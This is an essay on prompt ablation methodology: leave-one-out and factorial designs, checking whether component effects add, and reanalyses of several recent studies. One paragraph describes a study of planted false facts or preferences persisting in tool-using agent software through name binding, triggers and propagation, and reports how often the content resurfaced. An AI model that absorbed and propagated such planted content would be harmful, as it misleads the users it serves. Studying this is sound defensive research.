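In an ablation, researchers remove one part of a prompt and measure what changes. In a leave-one-out ablation, they start from the finished prompt, delete one part, measure the rate, then put the part back and delete the next. The line-by-line ablation of Claude Code's system prompt, which a later section describes, used this design. In a cumulative ablation, they start from a bare prompt and add the parts one after another, leaving each in place. Both designs need far fewer versions of the prompt than testing every combination. For a prompt with ten parts, a leave-one-out ablation needs twelve versions instead of 1,024: the full prompt, ten prompts that each lack one part, and a baseline that lacks all ten.

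These studies measure each part's effect in only one setting. A leave-one-out ablation measures it when all the other parts are present, and a cumulative ablation measures it when only the parts the researchers happened to add earlier are present. Neither measures interactions directly, but a leave-one-out ablation with a baseline allows a rough check for them.

### The sum check

A part's drop is how far the rate falls when only that part is removed from the full prompt. The total gain is the full prompt's rate minus the baseline rate. If effects add in percentage points, the drops sum to the total gain. If every part is needed, removing any one loses the whole gain, so the drops sum to the gain times the number of parts. If the parts are redundant, the remaining parts make up for the missing one, so the drops sum to less than the gain. The invented prompts below each have four parts, a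 baseline rate of 10% and a full-prompt rate of 50%.

| How the parts work | Four drops | Sum of drops | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects add | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 40 | 40 |
| All four are needed | 40, 40, 40, 40 | 160 | 40 |
| Any one is enough | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 40 |
| First two work only as a pair, either of the last two is enough | 20, 20, 0, 0 | 40 | 40 |

The last row shows that the sum of the separate effects can match the combined effect even when every part's effect depends on another part. The first two parts add 20 points only when both are present. Either of the other two adds 20 points, and having both adds no more. The first pair therefore adds 20 points more than the sum of its separate effects, and the second pair adds 20 points less, so the two differences cancel.

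The dividends from the previous section explain why. Deleting a part removes the dividend of every group it belongs to, so summing the drops counts a pair's dividend twice and a three-way dividend three times, while the total gain counts each once. The sum of the drops minus the gain therefore equals the sum of all the pair dividends, plus twice the three-way dividends, and so on. With two parts, this difference is the interaction in percentage points. With more parts, a mismatch still shows that the effects do not add, but the drops can also sum to the gain because positive and negative interactions cancel.

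The check is also noisy, because every drop is measured from the full prompt's rate. With four parts, any error in that rate is tripled in the comparison, so the full prompt should get more runs than the others.

A cumulative ablation can't show whether the parts interact. Each step starts where the last one ended, so the steps always sum to the total gain. With two parts, the first step measures the first part's separate effect, and the second step measures the second part's separate effect plus any interaction between them.

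### PRIME

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *PRIME*, ran a leave-one-out ablation on a chess puzzle. The model sees a board with all but one queen placed and has to name the column where the last queen is safe from the others. The baseline prompt simply asked for the placement. The optimised prompt added a list of the constraints, a procedure for checking each column, worked examples and a fixed output format. They conclude that its effectiveness comes from the "synergistic combination of multiple components". Their accuracy figures, in per cent, give the following sums:

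| | 8B model | 30B model | 120B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 83.8 | 94.3 | 96.4 |
| Drop without worked examples | 11.7 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| Drop without constraint list | 18.4 | 9.1 | 4.6 |
| Drop without checking procedure | 24.9 | 15.7 | 8.1 |
| Drop without output format | 4.6 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| **Sum of drops** | **59.6** | **31.6** | **15.7** |
| Baseline | 24.3 | 45.2 | 57.8 |
| **Total gain** | **59.5** | **49.1** | **38.6** |

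For the smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, the drops sum almost exactly to the gain. If all four parts had been necessary for any gain, the drops would have summed to 238 points. For the two larger models, the sum is less than the gain, which suggests redundancy, the opposite of synergy, when effects are measured in percentage points.

Much of that shortfall is probably a ceiling effect, since the full prompts score 94.3% and 96.4%. In log-odds, the shortfall nearly disappears for the 120B model, where the drops sum to 2.84 against a gain of 2.97, and becomes a small surplus for the 30B model, where they sum to 3.55 against 3.00. For the 8B model, the drops sum to 3.29 against a gain of 2.78.

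None of these gaps is large compared with the noise. The main experiment used 200 puzzles per model and prompt. If the ablation did too, and the errors were independent, the 8B comparison has a standard error of about 11 points, or 0.7 in log-odds. The near-perfect match is therefore partly luck, and the ablation could have missed moderate synergy or redundancy. Still, the figures do not support the claim of synergy. Xu and colleagues may mean only that the parts address different aspects of the task, which is compatible with additive effects.

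### Sums that do not match

*CADENCE* (2026) applies the sum check explicitly, but to the components of a training method instead of a prompt. On school mathematics problems, the accuracy drops from removing each component separately add up to 18.5 points, while removing all of them together lowered accuracy by 6.7 points. The paper correctly interprets the surplus as a sign of positive interactions. However, it also describes the whole as "greater than the sum of removals", which is backwards because 6.7 is less than 18.5.

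The opposite mismatch appears in *Fine-resolution land-use segmentation and synthetic image-label augmentation in the Kathmandu Valley* (2026), a study of an image model. Removing four components one at a time produces drops that sum to 0.028 on its accuracy measure, but the full model beats the bare one by 0.093. The researchers' explanation is that the components overlap, so the others compensate when one is missing. However, they never trained the full design with all four switched off, so the bare model may differ from it in other ways. Those differences would count towards the gain without appearing in any drop. A prompt study likewise needs a baseline that is the same prompt without the parts under study.

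Redundancy makes useful parts of a prompt look dispensable when they are deleted one at a time. In *Case-Level Verification in Scanner-LLM Cascades* (2026), a model with a five-part prompt reviewed a scanner's alerts and filtered out 47.6% of the false alarms. Deleting any one of three parts (the description of page layout, the advice on locating evidence or the warning about pitfalls) raised that share to 52.4%. Deleting all three lowered it to 33.3%, whereas it would have risen to 61.9% if the separate effects were additive.

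A developer who relied on the single-deletion results would have removed three passages and made this measure worse. The evidence is weak because the test was probably small. All the rates are multiples of one twenty-first, which suggests that it contained 21 false alarms and that each 4.8-point improvement was a single alert. On that count, the predicted and actual results differ by six alerts. The comparison points to an interaction among the three deleted parts. The researchers instead describe an interaction between the two remaining parts, but both were present in every prompt compared. The results still support their recommendation that ablations also remove parts together.

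*Which Mathematical Context Supports Target-Aligned Conjecture Generation?* (2026) tested prompts that gave a model several kinds of background for proposing mathematical conjectures. Removing any one kind changed the quality score by at most 0.021 from 0.931. A second score measured how well the conjectures matched the target. It fell most when the structural constraints were removed, by 0.087 from 0.607, but this drop narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. These small changes from removing one kind of background do not show that the model could do without several kinds at once.

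The effect of removing a part also depends on the task. In *From Monolithic to Modular* (2026), deleting the role from an optimised prompt raised the score on a reading test by 0.021 and lowered it on a tool-use test by 0.074.

### A prohibition that helped only at the end

A cumulative ablation in Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026), *Spurious Prompts*, may show a much stronger kind of dependence. The researchers looked for system prompts that improve accuracy without mentioning the task. A language model wrote 24 candidates, many in the style of a ritual or a secret dossier, and a filter rejected any that used words related to the task. Three rounds of scoring and rewriting followed. The best prompts from five searches for Qwen3.5-0.8B (0.8 billion parameters) on the murder mysteries in the MuSR benchmark had the same seven components: format, duty, voice, role, output, reframing and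 prohibition.

The researchers then rebuilt a prompt, starting with only its format component and adding whichever component raised accuracy most at each step. Format alone scored close to chance. Adding duty, voice and role raised accuracy substantially, but adding output and reframing then lowered it. Prohibition was added last and, according to Batorski and colleagues, gave the largest final gain.

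They do not say so, but their selection rule implies that adding prohibition lowered accuracy before reframing was in the prompt and raised it afterward. Prohibition was available when they added output, which lowered accuracy but was still the best choice, so prohibition must have lowered it at least as much. One step later they added reframing, which also lowered accuracy, and prohibition would again have done no better. Once reframing was in the prompt, adding prohibition raised accuracy.

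The effects of reframing and prohibition depend on each other. Suppose that adding reframing to the first five components lowered accuracy by r points, and that adding prohibition then raised it by g. Adding prohibition instead of reframing would have lowered accuracy by at least r. Adding reframing to that prompt would then have led to the same final score, a gain of at least g. So each component lowers accuracy without the other and raises it with the other. This reversed pattern appears on every scale.

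All this assumes that the researchers followed their rule exactly and that the differences are real, and the second assumption is doubtful. The baseline scores on MuSR are all multiples of 2%, which suggests about 50 test questions and a standard error of about 7 points per score. The spurious prompts averaged 59.2% on this model, against 60% for a plain request to think step by step. If chance is 50%, as in a choice between two suspects, the spurious prompts beat guessing by fewer than five questions on average. Choosing the best of several noisy scores also favours lucky ones, which makes a decline at the next step more likely.

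Another problem is that the search chose the complete prompt because it scored well, so removing any component would probably lower the score. Batorski and colleagues write that accuracy drops whenever any single component is absent, but their sequence contains only one prompt with exactly one component missing, the one without the prohibition.

The labels may not describe what affects accuracy. On GPQA, prompts made mostly of meaningless strings raised accuracy about as much as readable spurious prompts for a 27B model (55.2% against 54.4%), but somewhat less for the 0.8B model (29.3% against 32.2%). Spurious prompts also transferred poorly between models and between most benchmarks, so the result for one small model on one test may not hold for others.

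A direct test would compare the first five components alone, with reframing, with prohibition, and with both. The selection rule already required all four scores, so publishing the rejected candidates' scores would show whether the reversal occurred. Repeating the four conditions on several hundred new questions would show whether the reversal was more than noise.

### Two additions to the car-wash question

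Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, used a question that many models get wrong. A user wants to wash a car, the car wash is 100 metres away, and the user asks whether to walk or drive. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Jo tested two additions to a prompt that cast Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an expert adviser. One was STAR, an interview technique that made the model set out the Situation, Task, Action and Result. The other was a user profile, which included the car's model and its location in the driveway.

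| Prompt, with the role in every case | Answered "drive" |
|---|---|
| Neither addition | 0 of 20 (0%) |
| STAR | 17 of 20 (85%) |
| Profile | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| STAR and profile | 19 of 20 (95%) |

Adding the percentage points would give 115%, which is impossible. If the additions act as independent causes, the expected rate is 89.5%, or about 18 answers out of 20, so the observed 19 gives no sign that the additions strengthen or weaken each other. If their effects add in log-odds and the starting rate is close to zero, the expected rate is nearly 100%, which is also consistent with 19 out of 20. Jo ran the combined condition about six days after the others and acknowledges that the service might have changed in between.

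The summary of the results as separate contributions is less well supported. It attributes 85 points to STAR, 10 to the profile and 5 to a further block of retrieved context, but these parts were added cumulatively, so the size of each gain depends on the order. If the profile had come first, it would have added 30 points and STAR 65. The last two gains are also only two answers and one answer out of 20, too few to support the conclusion that perfect reliability requires both the profile and the retrieved context.

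Jo also concludes that the role does nothing, since the model scored 0 out of 20 both with only the role and with no system prompt. But every prompt with STAR also contained the role, so the study cannot rule out a gated effect, in which the role has no effect alone but STAR works less well without it.

#### Did STAR make the model notice the car?

The proposed mechanism is STAR's Task step. In all 17 correct answers with STAR, the model wrote a task about the car, such as getting it to the car wash. In the three wrong ones, it wrote a task about the person. Writing down the goal may have brought out the hidden requirement, or a model already inclined towards driving may have tended to mention the car. Supplying the Task line in both versions, or deleting only that step from STAR, would help to separate these explanations.

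A correct answer does not prove that the model took the requirement into account. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared questions with near-copies in which the requirement no longer applies. For example, someone going to the car wash to buy a gift card can walk. A prompt that only pushes a model towards driving would do well on Jo's question and badly on the copy. The researchers tried three reasoning instructions on four models, and only one of the twelve combinations significantly improved a model's ability to tell the paired questions apart. That combination was DeepSeek R1 with an instruction to break the goal into steps, much as STAR's Task step does, and the gain was about 4 points. The same instruction reduced GPT-OSS-120B's ability to tell the questions apart by about 6 points. The researchers did not test STAR, but Jo's study needs the same control.

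Their measurements also show how additive effects can produce a large change in answers. In seven open models, they varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and recorded the log-odds of "walk" against "drive". The log-odds fell with distance in a similar way whether the user wanted a car wash or a coffee. Needing the car lowered them by a roughly constant amount, between 2.0 and 10.1 depending on the model. An instruction that lowered the log-odds by a similar amount could raise the rate of "drive" from almost nothing to a large majority without changing how the model uses the need for the car.

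The ranking of the two additions may depend on the model. In the forum post *The Car Wash Problem*, Wang reports that Qwen3-14B scored 80% with a profile and 20% with STAR, the reverse of Jo's ranking. This evidence is weak because it comes from 100 trials across five conditions.

### "Instruction dilution"

Jo had first seen the correct answer in InterviewMate, a tool that coaches people during job interviews and has STAR in its system prompt. When the tool later began to answer "walk" instead, Jo tested the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026). With the ten-line prompt of role and STAR, the model answered correctly in all 20 initial runs and all 100 later ones. With the same STAR steps inside InterviewMate's production prompt of more than 60 lines, it answered correctly in 0 of 20 runs with one career profile and 6 of 20 with another. Jo calls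 this loss instruction dilution.

The difference is far too large to be chance, and it shows that a perfect score in a short prompt does not predict the score in a longer one. It does not by itself show that the production prompt weakens STAR, because Jo did not test Sonnet 4.6 with the production prompt alone or with neither the production prompt nor STAR.

If the effects of STAR and the production prompt added in percentage points, the 0% result would require Sonnet 4.6 to answer "drive" every time with no system prompt and never with the production prompt minus STAR. STAR would then have no effect in either setting. So, taking the rates at face value, either STAR's effect depends on the prompt around it, or STAR has no effect on this model and the production prompt alone causes the drop to 0%.

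The second possibility is plausible. Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* put a 50-metre version of the question to each model ten times with no system prompt. Claude Opus 4.6 was right every time, and every other Claude model in the test was wrong every time. The results do not list Sonnet 4.6 by name. A model released after Sonnet 4.5 might have answered correctly without help, and twenty runs without a system prompt would have shown whether it could.

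#### Did the answer come before the reasoning?

Jo's explanation is that phrases such as "Lead with specifics" make the model state its conclusion first, so STAR comes too late to affect it. The main evidence is one response that opened by recommending walking, worked through STAR, noted that the car had to be there and ended by recommending driving. It came from a separate manual test that used a different profile, included a copy of the original STAR prompt in the custom instructions and gave the distance as 50 metres.

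In the experiment itself, responses like this were uncommon, if they occurred at all. Jo also counted how often the model mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash. It never did with the first profile, but it did in 7 runs with the second, 2 of which recommended driving. At most 5 of the 34 failed runs could therefore have contained correct reasoning that came too late. Another 4 runs recommended driving without mentioning the requirement.

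Even those five may have another explanation, because models sometimes notice an obstacle and carry on regardless. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 1,145 tasks that each contained a hidden impossibility and were chosen because they tend to cause failures. GLM-5.1 recognised the problem but went along with the task in 44% of all cases, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 13.5%. In about a tenth of the failures in Jo's first study, the model likewise acknowledged that the car had to be there and then recommended walking, even though none of those prompts contained InterviewMate's style rules.

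These counts don't rule out a weaker version of the explanation, in which an early "walk" leads the model to justify that answer and never look for the requirement. But the model might also have skipped STAR altogether. The printed production prompt sets a length of 30 to 60 words for most answers, which leaves little room for four steps, and it gives the model the role of a job candidate instead of an expert adviser. It also does not contain "Point first", one of the two phrases Jo blames.

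Besides the two missing conditions, four versions of the production prompt would help separate these explanations: one without "Lead with specifics", one without the word limit, one with the original adviser role, and one that tells the model to give its recommendation last. Replacing the style rules with neutral text of the same length would test whether length alone dilutes STAR. Jo proposes testing prompts of intermediate length and moving STAR to different positions. These tests would show where the loss begins but might not show its cause, because a longer production prompt also contains more rules that conflict with STAR.

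## Experiments that vary several parts together

A full factorial experiment tests every combination of the parts under study, including those missed by studies that vary one part at a time. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a methods guide for engineers, illustrates the need with a scheduling rule that speeds up a computer system only when the load is high and job sizes vary widely. An engineer who increases only the load or only the variation in job sizes sees no benefit.

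Even when an experiment tests every combination, the analysis can misstate an interaction by subtracting the wrong terms. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) tests requests for code under 27 conditions, combining three versions each of output format, persona and urgency. It defines the three-way interaction as the joint score minus the baseline and the three separate effects, but that quantity also contains every interaction between pairs. If a strict format and an urgent tone together lowered the score by 10 points more than their separate effects predict, and the persona had no effect, the formula would still give a three-way interaction of −10. The dividend formula described earlier avoids this by subtracting the pairwise interactions as well.

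### Five parts of an agent

Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all 32 combinations of five blocks of text in the system prompt of an agent, a model that works in steps and can call tools. The tool-use block defines three commands, Search, Lookup and Finish. With the planning block, the model is instructed to decide before each action what information it needs. The memory block adds an instruction to keep a running record of facts, the reasoning block one to set out evidence, gaps and the next step, and the reflection block one to consider after each result whether it is getting closer to an answer.

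The main test used Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on 100 HotpotQA questions, which each require several facts to answer. The score (F1) measures word overlap with the correct answer, from 0 to 1. Liu ran all 32 combinations with one random seed, then extended 16 of them to ten seeds.

Over ten seeds, the agent with only the tool-use block scored 0.233 and the agent with all five blocks scored 0.177 (p = 0.023). Liu calls this "cross-component interference" and reports a 32% degradation, although a fall from 0.233 to 0.177 is 24%. All ten larger prompts in the ten-seed results scored below tool use alone, six of them significantly. Liu added four blocks one at a time, and only reflection lowered the score significantly.

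A harmful block may do the same harm in every prompt, so harm alone is not evidence of an interaction. Liu's clearest claim of dependence is that reasoning and reflection each hurt the agent when added separately to tool use, but offset that harm when added together. The table below gives the scores needed to check this claim and the interactions calculated from them.

| Blocks in the prompt | 8B model, one seed | 8B model, ten seeds | 70B model, one seed |
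|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.047 | – | 0.101 |
| Reasoning | 0.099 | – | 0.100 |
| Reflection | 0.050 | – | 0.079 |
| Reasoning and reflection | 0.054 | – | 0.110 |
| Tool use | 0.284 | 0.233 | 0.369 |
| Tool use, reasoning | 0.217 | 0.215 | 0.391 |
| Tool use, reflection | 0.212 | 0.193 | 0.441 |
| Tool use, reasoning and reflection | 0.271 | 0.220 | 0.441 |
| **Interaction of reasoning and reflection without tool use** | **−0.048** | – | **+0.032** |
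| **The same interaction with tool use** | **+0.126** | **+0.045** | **−0.022** |
| **Difference (three-way term)** | **+0.174** | – | **−0.054** |

With one seed, the three-way term is large compared with the scores themselves, but its 95% interval runs from 0.004 to 0.352, and Liu presents it as exploratory. Liu also singled it out as the largest interaction in the data. Five parts have 26 possible interactions, and the largest of many noisy estimates is usually too large.

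The ten-seed means support this. The interaction with tool use falls from 0.126 with the original seed to a mean of 0.045 across all ten, and the nine other seeds average about 0.036. The three-way term cannot be recalculated because the ten-seed results include no prompts without tool use. On the 70B model, the three-way term has the opposite sign.

The rest of the 32-cell table gives another reason for doubt. The three-way difference is 0.163 when the prompt includes the planning block, close to the original, but −0.003 when it includes the memory block. The same arithmetic therefore gives a four-way term of −0.177 involving memory, slightly larger in magnitude than the synergy Liu highlights. There is no obvious reason why a request to keep notes should cancel the synergy almost exactly, and noise in a handful of cells would produce the same pattern.

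Liu's main example of a sign reversal is no firmer. Adding the reasoning block to tool use alone lowered the score by 0.067, whereas adding it to tool use, planning and reflection raised the score from 0.160 to 0.254. Over ten seeds, the loss shrinks to 0.018 and the prompt with all four parts averages 0.170. The published ten-seed table omits the same prompt without the reasoning block. If that prompt still scored 0.160 over ten seeds, the gain would be 0.010 instead of 0.094.

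### A good fit for the additive model

Liu also fitted two regression models to the 32 scores. The first gives each block one fixed effect, and the second adds a term for every pair of blocks. Adding the pair terms raised the variance explained from 91.6% to 93.7%. When Liu left out one score at a time and predicted it from the rest, the simpler model did better, at 87.2% against 74.8%. Liu concludes that the interference is mainly additive and that developers can assess each block independently.

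Most of the 91.6% comes from one block, tool use. In a calculation from the published scores, it accounts for 86% of the variance, the separate effects of the other four blocks for 5.5%, and interactions and noise for the remaining 8.4%. Among prompts with the same tool-use setting, the additive model therefore explains only about 39% of the variation, so its overall fit is weak evidence that the other four blocks act independently.

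Planning lowers the average score by 0.032 with tool use and by 0.034 without it, which is as close to additive as these data could show. Memory lowers it by 0.029 with tool use and by 0.010 without, though scores without tool use are already low, which limits how far they can fall. The additive model's typical error is about 0.03, and the standard deviation of a single prompt's score between seeds ranges from 0.027 to 0.049, so one run per combination is too noisy to show whether moderate interactions exist.

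The ten-seed means allow a cleaner check of whether the effects are additive among prompts with tool use. Added singly, memory lowered the score by 0.006, planning by 0.011, reasoning by 0.018 and reflection by 0.040. If these effects were additive, the prompt with all five blocks would score 0.158, but it scored 0.177. For the other five prompts with two or more added blocks, the errors range from −0.023 to +0.045, and the largest is for the prompt that adds reasoning and reflection. Each mean has a standard error of about 0.01, and a prediction combines several means, so only the error for that pair stands out at all.

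Elsewhere in the paper, Liu argues that no ranking of blocks can be reliable because a block's value depends on what is already present. This is hard to reconcile with the advice to assess blocks independently. As evidence, Liu reports that a block contributed more to a larger prompt than to a smaller one contained within it in 183 of 325 comparisons, or 56% (95% interval 43% to 66%). If the effects added exactly, noise would produce about half, which is within that interval. Liu puts more weight on the median ratio between the two contributions, which is 0.52 instead of 1, but ratios of small, noisy numbers tend to fall below 1 even when the true contributions are equal.

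### A part that the others need

Tool use dominates partly because the block that defines Search and Lookup also defines Finish, the command for submitting an answer. A prompt without that block gives the model no defined way to answer, a problem Liu acknowledges. The 16 prompts without the block scored between 0.000 and 0.099, and the 16 with it scored between 0.142 and 0.284. The reflection block contains questions about whether to search differently and whether to submit an answer, which have little practical meaning if the prompt defines neither action.

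This is a real dependence, in which one instruction refers to something that only another passage supplies. A careful reader of the prompt could predict it without running an experiment. Including the Finish command in every prompt would separate the value of searching from the ability to submit an answer.

A precondition can also leave an experiment with almost nothing to say about the remaining parts. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, studied how planted content, such as a false fact or an unwanted preference, persists in software built around a model. The experiment switched three mechanisms on and off. Name binding attaches the planted content to a name that the agent looks up, event triggering reactivates it when something happens in the software, and propagation carries it into other contexts. With about 20 runs per cell, these shares of responses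 reflected the planted content:

| Mechanisms active | Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None, event triggering, propagation, or both of these | 0% | 0% |
| Name binding | 95% | 45% |
| Name binding and event triggering | 100% | 50% |
| Name binding and propagation | 70% | 50% |
| All three | 72% | 50% |

The first row covers four of the eight conditions. Wang notes that the zeros are partly built into the design, because removing name binding removes the content's route in. On Gemini, propagation lowered the rate by 25 to 28 percentage points with name binding and did not change it without. This is an interaction in percentage points, but the rate without name binding was already 0% and could not fall further. With half the cells fixed at zero, the design cannot show how event triggering and propagation would combine without name binding, and Wang chose not to fit interaction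 terms.

In an earlier version of the paper, Wang reported an interaction statistic from another factorial experiment, run without planted content. Wang later withdrew the statistic because nobody could reproduce it without the experiment's run-level data, which had not been released. Wang now says that the paper's results support no claim of positive synergy and that the question of non-additive effects remains open.

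### Other tasks, models and wordings

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Liu found a different best prompt. The 8B model solved 22% of 100 problems with tool use alone, 33% with reflection added, 43% with reflection and reasoning added, and 24% with all five blocks. Reflection therefore helps on mathematics and hurts on HotpotQA, although the tool-use block also differs between the two tests. The three-way term that Liu highlights on HotpotQA is only 0.01 on GSM8K.

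Liu attributes the full prompt's poor result to both planning and memory, but the table suggests that planning was mainly responsible. Adding memory to the best prompt lowered accuracy by 1 point, and then adding planning lowered it by another 18. Planning's Shapley value, which averages its effect across combinations of the other parts, is a loss of only 5.7 points. Planning may therefore lower accuracy much more in a full prompt than in a short one, but the results come from a single run of 100 problems.

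Liu also warns against greedy selection, in which a developer keeps adding whichever block helps most and stops when none does. Liu says that on GSM8K this procedure would stop at tool use, because adding any one block lowers accuracy, and would miss the best prompt. But in the paper's table, adding reflection raises accuracy from 22% to 33%. If the table lists the best prompts, as its title says, a greedy developer would add reflection, then reasoning, and reach the best one.

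Extra blocks lowered the scores of larger models less, or not at all. On the 70B model, 14 of the 15 prompts that added something to tool use scored higher than tool use alone. Claude Haiku 4.5, which Liu tested on eight prompts, showed no measurable difference, with every score between 0.395 and 0.398. But Liu also reports that memory lowered Haiku's score by 5% in one comparison. That would be a drop of about 0.02, several times the whole range of scores, so at least one of the figures must be wrong. If the scores really were flat, the blocks may have stopped interfering, or the model may have stopped needing them.

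#### Length, paraphrase and order

Longer prompts might do worse just because they are longer. To test this, Liu compared prompts containing two or four real blocks with prompts containing meaningless padding of the same length. The real prompts scored 0.198 and 0.177, and the padded ones scored 0.031 and 0.024. Liu concludes that content, not length, drives the interference. But the padded prompts scored no better than prompts without tool use, which suggests that the padding had replaced the tool-use block too. If so, the comparison shows only that an agent needs its tool instructions. A more informative control would keep the tool-use block and replace only the added blocks with padding.

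The main result, that tool use alone beat the full prompt, held under all three wordings of the blocks, with margins of 3%, 20% and 13%. But the ranking of six prompts correlated only weakly between wordings, at 0.14 to 0.49, so paraphrasing a block could easily change an interaction calculated from four of these prompts.

The order of the blocks also mattered. In a preliminary test of five orders, the best arrangement of planning and tool use scored 62% higher than the worst, a larger difference than the 32% advantage of tool use over the full prompt. A factorial experiment that fixes one order therefore measures interactions only for that order, and some of the effect it attributes to a combination may come from the position of each part.

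### Additive fit in 8,192 prompts

Liu contrasts the 91.6% with the 72% to 77% of the variance explained by an earlier additive model, which Liu mistakenly describes as pairwise. Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026) reported those figures in *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*, a study of how two open language models completed "3+2=". They placed one of seven short texts, or none, before the sum, along with any subset of ten worked examples, five right and five wrong. This gave 8 × 2¹⁰ = 8,192 prompts. They scored each prompt by dividing the probability that the next token was "5" by the probability of "5" after the sum alone.

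Adding interactions among the examples raised the share of variance explained to about 85% for Mistral-7B and 79% for GPT-OSS-20B. Most of the selected pairs included a wrong example. When both examples were wrong, the interaction was usually positive, meaning that the second wrong example did less additional harm than the first. Part of this may come from the scale, because a probability already lowered by one wrong example has less room to fall. Lauziere and colleagues did not include interactions between the instructions and the examples, so their results don't show whether any instruction worked only alongside certain examples.

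An additive model can fit well overall and still miss a particular prompt badly. The score of the bare sum is exactly 1, because it is divided by itself, but the additive models predict 1.6 for Mistral and 3.3 for GPT-OSS. A developer who used such a model to predict the effect of the first addition to a bare prompt could get the direction wrong.

The average effects are also easy to misread. "Pretend you're a math expert" barely changed Mistral's score but lowered GPT-OSS's by 3.1, nearly as much as the entire value predicted for the sum alone. The score counts only an immediate "5", so an instruction that led the model to begin with a sentence would appear harmful even if the sentence ended with the right answer.

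### A persona that hurts only in some prompts

The results of *Adaptive Prompting* (Spliethöver, Knebler and colleagues, 2025) show a much larger interaction. The researchers asked three models whether texts contained social bias, using five prompting techniques: a persona, a definition of bias, worked examples, a list of possible bias types, and a series of reasoning steps. The examples came in three versions, making 64 combinations. The researchers calculated Shapley interactions, which extend Shapley values to pairs of parts, and report strong ones, but show their sizes only as line widths in diagrams, so the scores for individual combinations are more informative.

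The table gives F1 scores on StereoSet, a collection of texts about stereotypes, for prompts that contain a definition and examples similar to the text in question.

| Model | No persona → persona, without reasoning steps | No persona → persona, with reasoning steps | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (70B) | 0.800 → 0.817 | 0.806 → 0.501 | −0.322 |
| Command-R (35B) | 0.683 → 0.671 | 0.570 → 0.629 | +0.071 |
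| Mistral (7B) | 0.775 → 0.776 | 0.800 → 0.798 | −0.003 |

For Llama 3, the best prompt in the experiment includes the persona, but when reasoning steps are added, the same persona makes the prompt perform much worse. The test set has 637 texts, so sampling error cannot plausibly explain a gap this large.

The effect also appears in the training data, which the researchers ran with five seeds. When Llama 3's prompt contained similar examples and no definition, adding the persona raised accuracy by 1 point on StereoSet, left it unchanged on a collection of social media posts and lowered it by 3 points on a collection of statements with their social context. When the prompt also contained reasoning steps, adding the persona lowered accuracy by 16, 12 and 14 points respectively. The texts differ, and the personas and reasoning steps were written separately for each collection, so a quirk of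 one wording is unlikely to explain the effect.

The problem also seems to depend on the examples. On StereoSet, with reasoning steps but neither examples nor a definition, the persona raised Llama 3's accuracy from 70% to 72%. Someone who tested the persona with only the reasoning steps, or only the examples, would not have found the problem.

Spliethöver and colleagues do not discuss this case, and its cause is unknown. With all three techniques, Llama 3's accuracy on StereoSet was 66.7%, the same as if it had answered "no" to every text. On the collection of statements, where 89% of the training texts are offensive, its accuracy fell to 54%. Both results are consistent with the model answering "no" more often. The reasoning steps ran as a chain of separate requests, so the way the software assembled the conversation may have contributed. Reading the answers would help show whether the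 model judged the texts differently or failed to follow the answer format.

### Order, labels and framing

Interactions can be just as large among features of a prompt that should not matter. Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, gave GPT-4 three sets of items, such as countries, and asked which of the last two was more like the first. They varied five features: whether the labels were letters or symbols, the order of the labels, the order of the sets, whether the question asked for the "closer" or the "farther" set, and whether it asked for an explanation. They tested 180 triplets of sets on all 32 resulting versions of the prompt. Since every set appeared in both positions and under both labels, an unbiased model would choose the first option half the time.

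GPT-4 chose the first option in 53.6% of cases when the sets were labelled with letters and in 73.4% when they were labelled with symbols. The order of the options had almost no effect with letters and a large effect with symbols, which is close to the gated pattern. Asking for an explanation reduced the share of first-option choices from 67.9% to 58.3%, and asking for the "farther" set instead of the "closer" one reduced it from 70.4% to 56.4%. These rates are far from 0% and 100%, so the differences appear in log-odds as well as in percentage points.

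The size and direction of these effects varied between models. Asking for an explanation reduced the order effect in GPT-4 but increased it in GPT-3. In a second experiment, Brucks and Toubia added the sentence "I have randomized the order and labels of these two items." GPT-4 still chose the first option about as often as before. Llama 3.1 began to choose the second option more often than the first, but it did so to the same extent when told that the researchers had chosen the order, so the claim about randomness did not cause the change. These models are all old now, and the results are weak evidence of how large the same effects are in current ones.

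Taking the majority answer over all 32 versions removed the bias. GPT-4 chose a given set 50.01% of the time, and Llama 3.1 chose it 50.06% of the time. This method suits a researcher who wants one fair answer and can send 32 requests, but it does not help a developer choose the single prompt that a product will use. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* also warns against averaging over conditions that matter separately, because the average can hide where a method works.

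### Repeated instructions

When the parts are copies of the same instruction, we would expect their effect to saturate, and Lavrenko (2026) found this in *Instruction Duplication as an Inference-Time Control Primitive*. The instruction asked for answers to medical questions in eight headed steps, including a provisional answer, the best alternative and a reconsideration. Lavrenko placed it in the system prompt, before the question, after the question, or in any combination of these positions, and tested seven models on 300 questions.

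With one copy of the instruction, the share of responses that included all eight steps was 88.8% when the copy was in the system prompt, 92.6% when it came before the question and 89.3% when it came after. The share was 91.5% to 94.5% with two copies and 93.2% with three. Lavrenko tested for synergy by adding the separate effects in percentage points, and found that the combined effects fell far below the sums. This was unavoidable because the analysis defines the rate without any instruction as 0%, so the system prompt copy and the copy before the question would together have to reach 181% to match their sum.

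Treating the copies as independent causes avoids the impossible prediction and still shows saturation. Used alone, the two copies left 11.2% and 7.4% of responses incomplete. If their failures were unrelated, using both would leave 0.8% incomplete, but it left 8.5%. The second copy evidently fails on many of the same questions and models as the first.

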